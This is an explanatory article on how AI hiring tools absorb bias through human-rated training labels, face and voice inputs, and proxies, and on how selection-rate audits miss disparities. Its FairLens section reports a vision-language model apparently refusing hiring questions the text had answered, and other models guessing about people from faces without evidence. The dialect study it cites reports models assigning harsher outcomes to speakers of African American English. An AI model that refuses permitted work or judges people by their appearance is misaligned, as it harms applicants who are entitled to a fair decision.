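Agan and colleagues concede that they cannot see how either algorithm works and that the two differ in other ways. They found that family members, who usually share the user's race, do not account for the News Feed result. When they asked 50 users what the study was about, none mentioned race, which suggests that users were not hiding their real preferences.

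The comparison has other weaknesses. For News Feed, users said how much they wanted to see a post, but for People You May Know they said how familiar the suggested person was, which is not a preference. The American sample was also young, mostly female and nearly 40% Asian. When the researchers reweighted it to resemble the US population, the News Feed estimate stayed at 1.2 places, but the People You May Know estimate moved to 0.35 places in favor of the user's own group, with a margin of error that extends past 1.2. The evidence for bias in News Feed is good, but the evidence that automatic behavior caused it, and that more deliberate behavior would have prevented it, is much weaker.

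### Interview ratings

None of these tests involved hiring, but a company that trains software on recruiters' ratings faces the same problem. If Agan and colleagues are right, ratings from a recruiter who skims each résumé will reflect the rater's reactions more than ratings from a panel that discusses each applicant. The company may not know which kind it has. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* that employers who use such a tool probably know nothing about the people whose ratings trained it.

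The researchers studied software that scores recorded interviews. The assessment firm that makes it, Aspiring Minds, employs two of them and had the chance to review the paper. They took 100 of the firm's interview videos and recruited graders in the United States and India. They randomly assigned graders to a transcript, the audio or the video, since a grader who reads a transcript can't react to a face. They also measured the graders' traits, including how much they trust their feelings as a source of information.

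Teodorescu and colleagues found that graders can differ systematically, and that software can account for some differences if developers measure them during training. This helps when one grader is harsher than another or reacts to things that others ignore. A reaction that all graders share would not appear as a difference between them, and hiring more graders with the same reaction would only make the model learn it more precisely.

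### Labels that record only first impressions

Some training data contain little besides strangers' reactions. The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset, widely used to train models that infer personality from video, has 10,000 YouTube clips of people talking to a camera, each about 15 seconds long. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled them. Each worker saw two clips side by side and chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic, organized, comfortable and imaginative. These five adjectives stood in for the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. The last question was "Who would you rather invite for a job interview?"

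The question did not mention a job, and the workers saw no résumés. Nobody checked how the people in the clips behaved at work or how they would score on a personality test. The labels therefore record *apparent* personality, the impression someone makes on strangers. The five trait scores together predicted the interview score with an R² of 0.91, so the interview label added little information beyond the general impression.

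In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) analyzed the workers' original choices. Most researchers had used only the score that the dataset's creators calculated for each clip from those choices. The table shows which group the workers chose more often on the interview question when the two people in a pair belonged to different groups. The percentages do not add up to 100% because some clips tied.

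| Pair | Workers' choices | Converted scores |
|---|---|---|
| African-American / Caucasian | 47.0% / 53.0% | 41.4% / 56.8% |
| African-American / Caucasian, both women | 45.6% / 54.4% | 37.7% / 60.5% |
| African-American / Caucasian, both men | 48.8% / 51.2% | 47.0% / 51.3% |
| Asian / Caucasian | 50.9% / 49.1% | 49.8% / 48.3% |
| Male / female | 48.2% / 51.8% | 44.7% / 53.6% |

The workers' preference for Caucasians over African-Americans was modest overall and came mostly from comparisons between women. Converting the choices into scores increased the preference from 6 points to 15.

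Averaging probably explains why. The conversion gives each clip a score based on all its comparisons, more than 60 on average, and the difference between two scores represents the chance that a worker would prefer one clip to the other. If that chance is 53%, workers would choose the second clip almost half the time, but the first would always have the higher score. A model trained on the scores therefore learns from labels that turn a slight preference into a consistent ranking.

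Workers also tended to choose the more attractive person, especially when comparing two women, and to prefer older men and younger women. Jacques Junior and colleagues examined attractiveness and age only among Caucasians, and used software to estimate both. The attractiveness software was trained on ratings from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27.

The people in the clips also differed in what they said, how they spoke and how well they had lit the room, so these results do not isolate a reaction to race. An earlier analysis, which *First Impressions* (2018) summarizes, found that gender mattered more than ethnicity in these labels. Jacques Junior and colleagues found the opposite in comparisons that involved African-Americans. The findings may differ partly because the earlier analysis used correlations over the whole dataset. A group that makes up 11% of the clips will produce a smaller correlation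 than a group that makes up half, even if the gap in scores is the same.

In 2017, the dataset's creators held a competition to predict the interview score and explain each prediction. The winning entry scored 0.92 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for predicting the average score for every clip. About 84% of the test clips came from videos that also supplied training clips, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the same person. The winning system also wrote a short justification for each decision. One recommended a woman for an interview because she seemed agreeable and emotionally stable, impressions "primarily gained from facial features."

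The organizers hoped the software could help explain why a biased person had disliked an applicant's face and denied them an interview. They did not want software that would itself reject people because of their faces. Jacques Junior and colleagues judged the technology unready for job interviews. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a newer model that infers apparent personality from faces, and advises against using the model's predictions for high-stakes decisions.

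Researchers still use the scores as correct answers, though. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, asked 27 AI models to rate the personality traits of the people in 1,104 of the clips, then to answer questions about specific behavior in each video, such as when an expression changed. On average, 51% of the correct ratings came from cases where the model had failed the questions about behavior. Kang and colleagues call this prejudice, because the model reached the right rating without identifying the evidence for it. But a rating counts as right if it matches the workers' impressions, so a model could identify every gesture, explain its reasoning well and still be marked correct for reproducing the workers' bias.

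### Records of success at work

An employer could avoid interviewers' impressions by training a model on sales, promotions and length of stay after hiring. These measures can also reflect how colleagues treat the person hired, as Hoey and Chan conceded, even though they seem more objective than a rating. For example, sales can depend on which territory a manager assigns and how much coworkers help.

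Suppose two groups of salespeople are equally able, but colleagues share fewer leads with the second group. In the first group, 80% stay for at least a year, compared with 65% in the second. If a model's inputs reveal an applicant's group, the model will learn to predict a 15-point lower chance of staying for applicants from the second group. The prediction will be accurate as long as colleagues keep behaving this way, and testing the model on next year's records would confirm it. Similarly, in Arrow's model of discrimination, employers' belief became accurate because they acted on it.

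The records alone don't show whether a worker did well because of ability or treatment. Teodorescu and colleagues mention research showing that people hired through an employee's referral often perform better and are less likely to leave. The employee may have recommended a good worker, or the worker may have done well because a friend was already there to help. A model trained on length of stay would favor referred applicants in either case.

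Bias at the hiring stage makes the records even harder to interpret, because employers have them only for the people they hired. Suppose the manager hires everyone who scores at least 6, but unease lowers the score of every dark-skinned applicant by 2 points. Those applicants then need a record worth 8 to get the job, instead of 6. If everyone is treated the same after being hired, the dark-skinned employees will sell more on average, and a model trained on sales could learn to favor applicants like them. If colleagues also withhold leads from dark-skinned employees, those employees will sell less than they otherwise would. Average sales could then look the same for both groups, even though the dark-skinned employees had to be better to get the job and received less help once they had it.

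## How race and appearance reach a model as inputs

A model can learn to react to dark skin most directly from a photograph or video of the applicant. The applicant's words can also contain clues to race, and deleting a field marked "race" removes neither the images nor those clues.

### Scoring a recorded interview

Software that scores video interviews usually analyzes the video, the sound and a transcript. It uses the video frames to estimate how strongly various facial muscles are moving, how large the face appears and how much the head and upper body move. It uses the sound to measure loudness and small irregularities in the voice. The software condenses each measurement into a few statistics, such as its median and range over the whole answer. A model trained on human ratings then turns these statistics into a score.

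In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) built such a scorer and tested each channel separately. The 733 participants, mostly upper-level undergraduates, recorded answers to six questions for a generic team-leader job. At least three research assistants rated each participant on expected job performance and on whether they would recommend hiring them.

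The researchers then picked 262 men and 262 women whose average human ratings were almost identical, so a model trained on those ratings had almost no average difference between the sexes to learn. An employer who selected the top 10% by these ratings would have chosen men and women at the same rate.

The table shows how closely each model's ranking matched the raters'. It also gives the impact ratio (the lower of the two selection rates divided by the higher) if an employer takes the model's top 10%. The last column shows how well a separate model could tell men from women using the same measurements, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

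| Channel | Correlation with raters | Impact ratio | Identifying gender (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Predictions from the face matched the raters least and produced the largest gap in selection. They also ranked women more accurately than men. Adding voice and face to the words improved the correlation by only 0.01, even though the raters had videos to judge from.

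The impact ratios are imprecise because they are based on selecting only 52 people, 10% of 524. If an employer chose 52 people at random, the ratio would average about 0.82, since an exact split of 26 and 26 is uncommon, and it would fall below the four-fifths threshold nearly half the time. The results for words and voice are therefore no worse than chance would produce, and the 0.76 for all three channels could also be due to chance. The 0.52 is harder to attribute to chance, because it corresponds to roughly 34 people of one sex and 18 of the other.

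Booth and colleagues repeated the test 100 times, and the face model fell below the four-fifths threshold in 99 of them. But they used the same 524 people each time, so the repetition can't rule out something peculiar to that group. They also compared only men with women, so their results don't show whether the face model would produce a similar gap between racial groups.

### What vendors score now

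HireVue, a vendor of video interviews, used to score candidates' faces. *In re HireVue*, by EPIC, a US privacy group that challenged the practice, cites the company as saying that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. HireVue stopped analyzing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). The company's research had found that better language analysis made candidates' words more predictive. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the face adds little.

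HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) also rules out tone of voice, body language and the applicant's surroundings. HireVue's interview scorer now uses one program to transcribe the answer, a language model to convert the transcript into numbers that represent its meaning, and a scoring model to turn those numbers into a rating for a skill such as adaptability. HireVue trained the scoring model on experts' ratings of earlier answers, with a penalty for differences between demographic groups. In a 2026 guide for employers, the company reports an average correlation of 0.69 with expert raters across 99,411 answers.

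Other vendors have made similar changes. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, gives the example of Talent Select AI, which analyzes only applicants' word choices. In its summary of the survey by Fabris and colleagues, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that several products have dropped visual signals because those signals encode race and gender.

Some vendors still try to read applicants' inner states, though. *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services* (Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined the websites of 229 hiring services that claimed to infer emotions and related states. The services promised more accurate hiring, a better fit with the company and protection against inauthentic applicants. Because the study looked only at sellers, it doesn't show how many applicants these services score.

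Voice has also returned in a different product. Hirevue (2026) launched a voice-based AI Interviewer in June, and its English test scores fluency and pronunciation. Pronunciation matters in some jobs, but it also carries information about where an applicant grew up.

An applicant's face can still affect the decision when the model scores only text. HireVue's guide suggests that recruiters look at the original recording, among other things, when a strong candidate gets an unexpectedly low score. A recruiter who watches it may react to the applicant's face. The experts whose ratings train the model may also react to applicants' faces if they watch the recordings. A text model could then learn part of their reaction from words that certain applicants tend to use.

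HireVue has published one test of whether this happens with attractiveness. *Beauty Bias* (Zuloaga, 2020) describes a neural network that the company trained, for research only, to rate applicants' looks. In one hiring process, human ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with attractiveness, while an algorithm that predicted objective job performance showed almost no correlation with it.

The second example is closer to the problem, because the algorithm learned from biased decisions. A clothing and housewares store had hired 10% of its applicants, and applicants rated 7 out of 10 for looks were twice as likely to get the job as those rated 3. Zuloaga reports a correlation of 0.87 between attractiveness and the store's decisions, compared with 0.15 for the algorithm trained on them, and concludes that the algorithm avoided the bias.

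That comparison may be misleading. The 0.87 was almost certainly calculated from averages for groups of similarly attractive applicants, which the article plots on a graph. Among individuals, doubling a small chance would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. If the 0.15 was calculated from individuals, the algorithm may have favored attractive applicants about as much as the store did. The article doesn't say whether the 0.15 is for individuals or groups, or how many applicants there were.

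### Personality scores from photographs

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated the Big Five personality traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from a single photograph of each. They found that these estimates, which they call the "Photo Big 5," predict where the graduates studied, what they earn and how their careers develop.

According to an earlier draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2024), the photographs came mainly from LinkedIn, and the scoring software was trained on people who submitted pictures of themselves and filled in a personality questionnaire. These self-reports are better labels than those in the ChaLearn dataset, which record strangers' impressions. When the developers tested the software on new people, its scores correlated with the questionnaire results at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait, so a photograph accounted for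 between 2% and 13% of the variation in people's answers.

Guenzel and colleagues then looked for the combination of traits associated with higher pay. In the first job after the MBA, the fifth of men who best matched this combination earned 8.4% more than the fifth who matched it least. For women, the difference was 11.8%. After the researchers controlled for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photo such as smiling and blurriness, the differences fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. By comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

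Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimated each person's pay from details such as employer, position, industry and location. The pay differences therefore mostly reflect which jobs people got, and employers decide that after meeting the applicant.

This is the main difficulty in interpreting the result. Suppose recruiters prefer people who look organized, even though looking organized has nothing to do with being organized. People with that look would get better jobs, and a photo-based score that picked up the look would predict their pay. The correlation would be real, but it would reflect recruiters' reactions rather than graduates' personalities. Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug shots predicted jailing in much the same way, because judges were responding to the face.

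Guenzel and colleagues give three reasons why faces might carry information about personality. Genes affect both, hormones affect both, and people's reactions to a face may shape its owner's personality. For example, someone with a babyish face may become more agreeable because others treat them as warm and submissive. All three explanations are possible, and the correlations with the questionnaires suggest that the photo scores contain some information about personality. But none of the explanations shows that this information is what raises pay, and the researchers leave the mechanism for others to study.

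A rough calculation shows how much personality would have to matter. If a photo score predicted pay only because it is a sign of self-reported personality, the pay gap between people with different personalities would have to be larger than the gap between people with different photo scores. It would be larger by a factor of one over the correlation. For men, this gives

8.4% / 0.36 = 23% and 8.4% / 0.14 = 60%

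So the fifth of people whose questionnaire answers go with the highest pay would have to earn between 23% and 60% more in their first job than the fifth whose answers go with the lowest. The calculation treats five traits as one and assumes that the correlations hold for MBA graduates. Even so, it suggests that at least part of the relationship probably comes from something other than self-reported personality.

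Controlling for attractiveness removes one possible reaction but leaves others, such as reactions to grooming or to a heavy face. The 2026 version adds that graduates tend to enter occupations that value their apparent traits and earn more when the traits match the job. One would expect this pattern if the scores measured personality, but also if employers hired people who looked suited to the job.

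Having graduates fill in a questionnaire could help separate the two explanations. If the photo score still predicted pay among people who gave the same answers, employers' reactions would become a much more likely explanation, although a trait the questionnaire missed could still be responsible. Well-paid people can also afford better portraits, but this is probably not the main reason the scores predict pay, because scores from LinkedIn photos closely matched scores from student directory photos taken an average of eight years earlier.

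The researchers have become more cautious about using the method in hiring. In the 2024 abstract, they called it suitable for wide adoption in research and hiring, while noting ethical concerns. In the 2026 abstract, they recommend it only for research and warn that its growing use in screening raises concerns about "statistical discrimination and individual autonomy." An employer who used it would be judging each applicant by the average of people with similar faces, and applicants can do little to change the shape of their faces.

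### Lessons from "criminal" faces

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues criticized studies that claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces, in one case with 97% accuracy. In that study, every "criminal" picture was a printed mug shot digitized with the same model of camera. The "non-criminal" pictures were photographs of live people from five other collections, converted from color to grayscale. A neural network could have scored 97% by recognizing the printing, the camera or the file format.

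Bowyer and colleagues also argue that better pictures would not help. They imagine photographs of one person taken before the person thinks of a crime, after planning it, after committing it, in prison and after release. No rule for labeling these pictures "criminal" makes sense, because neither planning a crime nor being convicted of one changes a face in a distinctive way. A mug shot shows only that the police arrested the person, not that the person committed a crime.

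The first criticism applies only weakly to the Photo Big 5, because the photographs of high and low earners came from the same website and the researchers controlled for several features of the pictures. The labels used to train the software also make more sense, because personality is fairly stable and a questionnaire measures it to some extent. The point about arrests is more relevant, because a job offer, like an arrest, depends partly on how someone else responds to the person.

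Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, point out that the usual audits don't test whether faces reveal anything about job performance. Comparing selection rates can show whether a face-based score favors one group, but a score that produces equal rates could still measure nothing relevant to the job.

### Showing a face to a general-purpose model

Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text, so an employer no longer needs special software to judge a face. A recruiter could upload a photograph and ask whether the person would make a good manager, though the photograph doesn't show this and the model should say so.

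In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested how often models give that answer. They showed eight models 1,505 photographs of real faces from a public dataset that labels each face by age, gender and race. Each model answered the same 69 questions about every face, 38 of them multiple choice. The questions covered hiring, law enforcement and health care.

Some questions contained all the necessary evidence. One was whether to invite a person to an interview, given that they had enough experience and qualifications for the job. The correct answer was yes, whatever the person's face looked like. Other questions could not be answered from a picture, such as whether someone in aviation was more likely to be a pilot or a flight attendant, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell."

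A model can respond to the second kind of question in three ways. It can refuse, which is correct. It can guess at about the same rate for everyone, which is wrong but may not disadvantage a group. Or its guesses can depend on the person's race, gender or age. The table shows how often each model guessed, averaged over the three fields, and the largest difference in this rate between demographic groups. The last column gives the share of correct answers to all the multiple-choice questions about hiring, including those that supplied the evidence.

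| Model | Guessed | Largest gap in guessing (points) | Correct on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2-reasoning | 6.9% | 4.4 | 67.4% |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% | 11.7 | 97.0% |
| CogVLM | 30.6% | 2.7 | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% | 9.3 | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 | 54.2% |

Llama-3.2-Vision almost never refused, yet it had the smallest gap between groups. Khazaie and colleagues use this to show that equal treatment is not enough, because a model can make unsupported judgments about every group equally often.

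Llama's guesses could still follow stereotypes despite the small gap, because the gap only compares how often a model guesses about each group. A model that called every man a pilot and every woman a flight attendant would have a gap of zero. The benchmark also compares how often each group receives an unfavorable answer, but that comparison leaves out the occupation questions because none of their answers counts as unfavorable. Both multiple-choice measures can therefore miss stereotyped guesses about occupation.

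A model can also refuse too often. GPT-5.2-reasoning rarely guessed but got only 67.4% of the hiring questions right, so it must have failed at least a quarter of those that supplied the evidence. These failures may include refusals to judge a person from a photograph even when the text answered the question, since the benchmark counts any answer outside the listed options as wrong. This could harm applicants if a hiring system treated a refusal as a low score.

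When the models had to make hiring judgments, the rate of unfavorable answers differed on average by only 1.9 percentage points between racial groups and 2.2 points between men and women. Some of the differences disadvantaged men. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave unfavorable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women.

The models also wrote free-text answers, which another language model checked for bias. It flagged about 17% of the answers about hiring, with rates ranging from 1.0% for GPT-5.2-reasoning to 33.2% for CogVLM. These figures are hard to interpret because the checker may have flagged some answers that only described other people's prejudices. One question invited such answers by asking what concerns a recruiter might have about the candidate.

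Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The photographs also differ in more than race. If the pictures of one group were darker or more casual, a model might respond to that. All but one of the models were fairly small and free for anyone to download, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest commercial models behave. The results still show that a model can pass a comparison between groups even if it judges nearly everyone without evidence.

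### Recovering a trait that nobody entered

A model may be able to infer an applicant's race even if the employer deletes race from the data and never shows the model the applicant's face. Fabris and colleagues note that a voice can act as a proxy for gender, and that an applicant's name and the languages on a résumé can indicate a migrant background.

No single clue has to be strong. Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and a certain hobby is twice as common in group B. Someone with that hobby is then twice as likely to belong to B as to A. If the same is true of a college, a neighborhood, a turn of phrase and a previous employer, and the clues are independent of one another, an applicant with all five has odds of

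2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1

of belonging to group B, or a probability of 97%. Real clues overlap, so the figure would usually be lower, but a résumé contains many more than five.

Booth and colleagues found that clues to gender can be spread across many of a model's inputs. Measurements of the voice identified gender almost perfectly, as expected given how much pitch differs between men and women, but measurements of the words alone also did much better than chance. The researchers repeatedly removed the ten remaining measurements that best predicted gender until a model could no longer tell men from women. They had to remove about a third of the measurements of words, 94% of those of the voice and essentially all of those of the face.

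The researchers also tried to hide gender by rescaling each measurement separately for men and women, so that both had the same average. This worked fairly well for the face and the voice, but for words, the ability to identify gender rose from 0.73 to 0.99, probably because most people never use most words. Before the rescaling, a man and a woman who never said "budget" both had a count of zero. Afterward, they had slightly different numbers that depended only on their gender, so a model could identify gender directly from those numbers.

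In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. Differences in body mass and disease did not explain the networks' accuracy, and they still did well after the researchers had badly degraded the images. The way technicians take and process X-rays may be part of the explanation, but there is no simple feature that a hospital could delete. A developer therefore can't rule out that a model's inputs reveal race just by looking through them.

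### Having the information and using it

None of this shows that a model *uses* race in its decisions. A network trained to identify race from an X-ray will learn to use any information that helps, but one trained to detect pneumonia may not use that information if it doesn't help predict the diagnoses in its training data.

How easily a model can recover a trait is a poor guide to how much harm the model will do. In the interview study, the voice measurements identified gender far better than the words did, yet the models trained on each had the same impact ratio. The researchers had matched men and women on their average ratings, so an applicant's gender did little to predict the rating. If the raters had marked women down by half a point, a model with access to the voice could have learned to do the same. The face measurements identified gender less well than the voice did but produced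 a much larger gap.

A model can disadvantage a group even if its inputs barely reveal who belongs to it. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second mention a certain neighborhood. If a model subtracts a point for mentioning it, the first group loses 0.2 points more on average, even though guessing an applicant's group from the neighborhood would be wrong 40% of the time. A developer who checked only whether race was easy to infer from this input might consider it safe.

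Testing whether a model uses a trait requires changing the signal for that trait and seeing whether the decision changes. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues did this with dialect. They gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writers. The texts didn't mention race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical criminal cases they were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. The models may have responded to the grammar without inferring anyone's race, but Black speakers of the dialect would be worse off either way.

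The text-only scorers that have replaced facial analysis can still receive some information about accent and dialect. HireVue lists both among the things its interview models do not consider, because the models score only a transcript. A transcript removes most of an accent, but accented speech can still cause transcription errors. HireVue reports an average error rate below 10% in English, though the rate may be higher for some speakers. Dialect includes grammar and vocabulary as well as sound, so much of it remains in the text. Removing the audio therefore does not prevent the models from marking speakers down for their dialect, though HireVue's penalty for group differences may prevent this.

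## What audits of selection rates show and miss

Most audits of hiring software group applicants by race and sex and compare the share of each group that the software recommended. They don't look inside the model, and they require little more than the software's decisions and the applicants' demographic details. Such an audit can show that one group is recommended less often than another, but it can't show why, and it can miss a reaction to appearance entirely.

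### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the employer or the software selects. The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disparity large enough to need explaining. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

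It is a rough rule. A tool that selects 99% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects the second group ten times as often. A tool that selects 2.0% and 1.5% fails over half a percentage point. Small samples cause trouble too, as in the video interview study by Booth and colleagues, where picking 52 people at random would have failed the rule nearly half the time. Researchers therefore usually add a test of statistical significance:

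z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 means a gap this large would be unlikely if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

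The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The published figure could still help someone who sues under another law.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 10 points in one and 5 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 12.8 points above the average, it will interview about 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

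Few employers have published audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and outsiders can't see whether an employer does any of these.

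The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. But it describes a change in the department's general approach, and hiring software may not be among its priorities.

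### How pooling hides a disparity

An audit's result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 20 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 44 of 120 | 0.92 |

Job A fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.8), but the pooled figures for both jobs pass easily. The tool selects applicants for job A at a much higher rate than for job B, and most of the Black applicants applied for job A. Their overall selection rate therefore looks high, even though white applicants for job A were selected much more often.

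Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of both white and Black applicants for job A, and 20% of both for job B. If 100 white and 20 Black applicants want job A, and 20 white and 100 Black applicants want job B, the pooled selection rates are 53% for white applicants and 27% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.50, although the tool selected both groups at the same rate within each job.

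### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pooling data had hidden disparities in real hiring software. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The vendor had no right to veto the findings. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

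Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and employers usually reject the rest without further review.

In a 2023 paper, researchers from pymetrics analyzed selection rates for all positions together and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Their paper reports 0.84 for Black applicants, apparently because it averages over positions and compares each group with the most selected group at each one. They then tested each position that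 had enough applicants of known race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82. The same procedure flagged only four positions for white applicants, which also suggests that chance doesn't explain the pattern.

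If the models had recommended Black applicants at the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications (about 29%) would have succeeded. This figure probably overstates the underlying gap somewhat, because choosing positions with large gaps also favors those where chance widened the gap.

Grouping positions by occupation again hid most of the disparities. The pooled ratio for Black women was 0.803, just above the threshold, but 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

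Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, and point out that New York's guidance seems to do the opposite. In its worked example, a vendor combines data from several employers into one set of ratios. Pooling the data makes it easier to get enough applicants for a reliable figure, but an employer could then publish a reassuring ratio that reveals little about its own jobs.

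An earlier outside audit, which pymetrics paid for, was also favorable. In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues examined seven of the company's models and found that it constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact. The two findings can both be true, because a constraint in training applies to the people in the training data, and later applicants for a particular job may play the games differently. An audit before deployment therefore can't replace counting the outcomes afterward.

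About 60% of applicants in the new study did not report their race. This probably makes the count of affected people too low, as Bommasani and colleagues expect, but the ratios could be off in either direction if people who withhold their race tend to play differently. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city. The four-fifths rule is a useful yardstick for their applications, but US law would not cover most jobs abroad. Even for US jobs, adverse impact is grounds for an investigation and does not by itself make a tool illegal.

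### Rejected by every employer

An impact ratio describes groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals keep failing. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants from one employer to the next. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. If each position had independently turned away the average 42% of applicants, only about 3% would have failed at all four:

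0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 0.03

The paper's headline figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them. This is based on only 522 applicants, about 21 of whom were rejected every time. The result for four positions is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 applicants.

Part of the explanation is that the vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. An applicant who played badly once could therefore fail at several companies for most of a year.

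Bommasani and colleagues also argue that shared software makes rejections more uniform than ordinary hiring does. They base the comparison on an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, so several careful managers might reject the same person for good reason. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the repetition comes from sharing a vendor.

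No applicant seems to have been rejected by every model. When the vendor ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. However, people can't apply everywhere. In a simulation where applicants applied only to jobs connected to the ones they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

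Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against concluding that shared algorithms are bad from a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop is vulnerable to a single disease. Their caution is reasonable, since a shared model could be fairer than the managers it replaces. But if a model has learned a reaction to appearance, sharing it removes one protection applicants used to have, the chance that the next manager would react differently.

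### A racial gap without a face

It is hard to tell what caused an unequal selection rate from the rate alone. Some of pymetrics' game-based models recommended Black applicants much less often, although the models receive no photograph, voice or name and so cannot react to an applicant's skin color.

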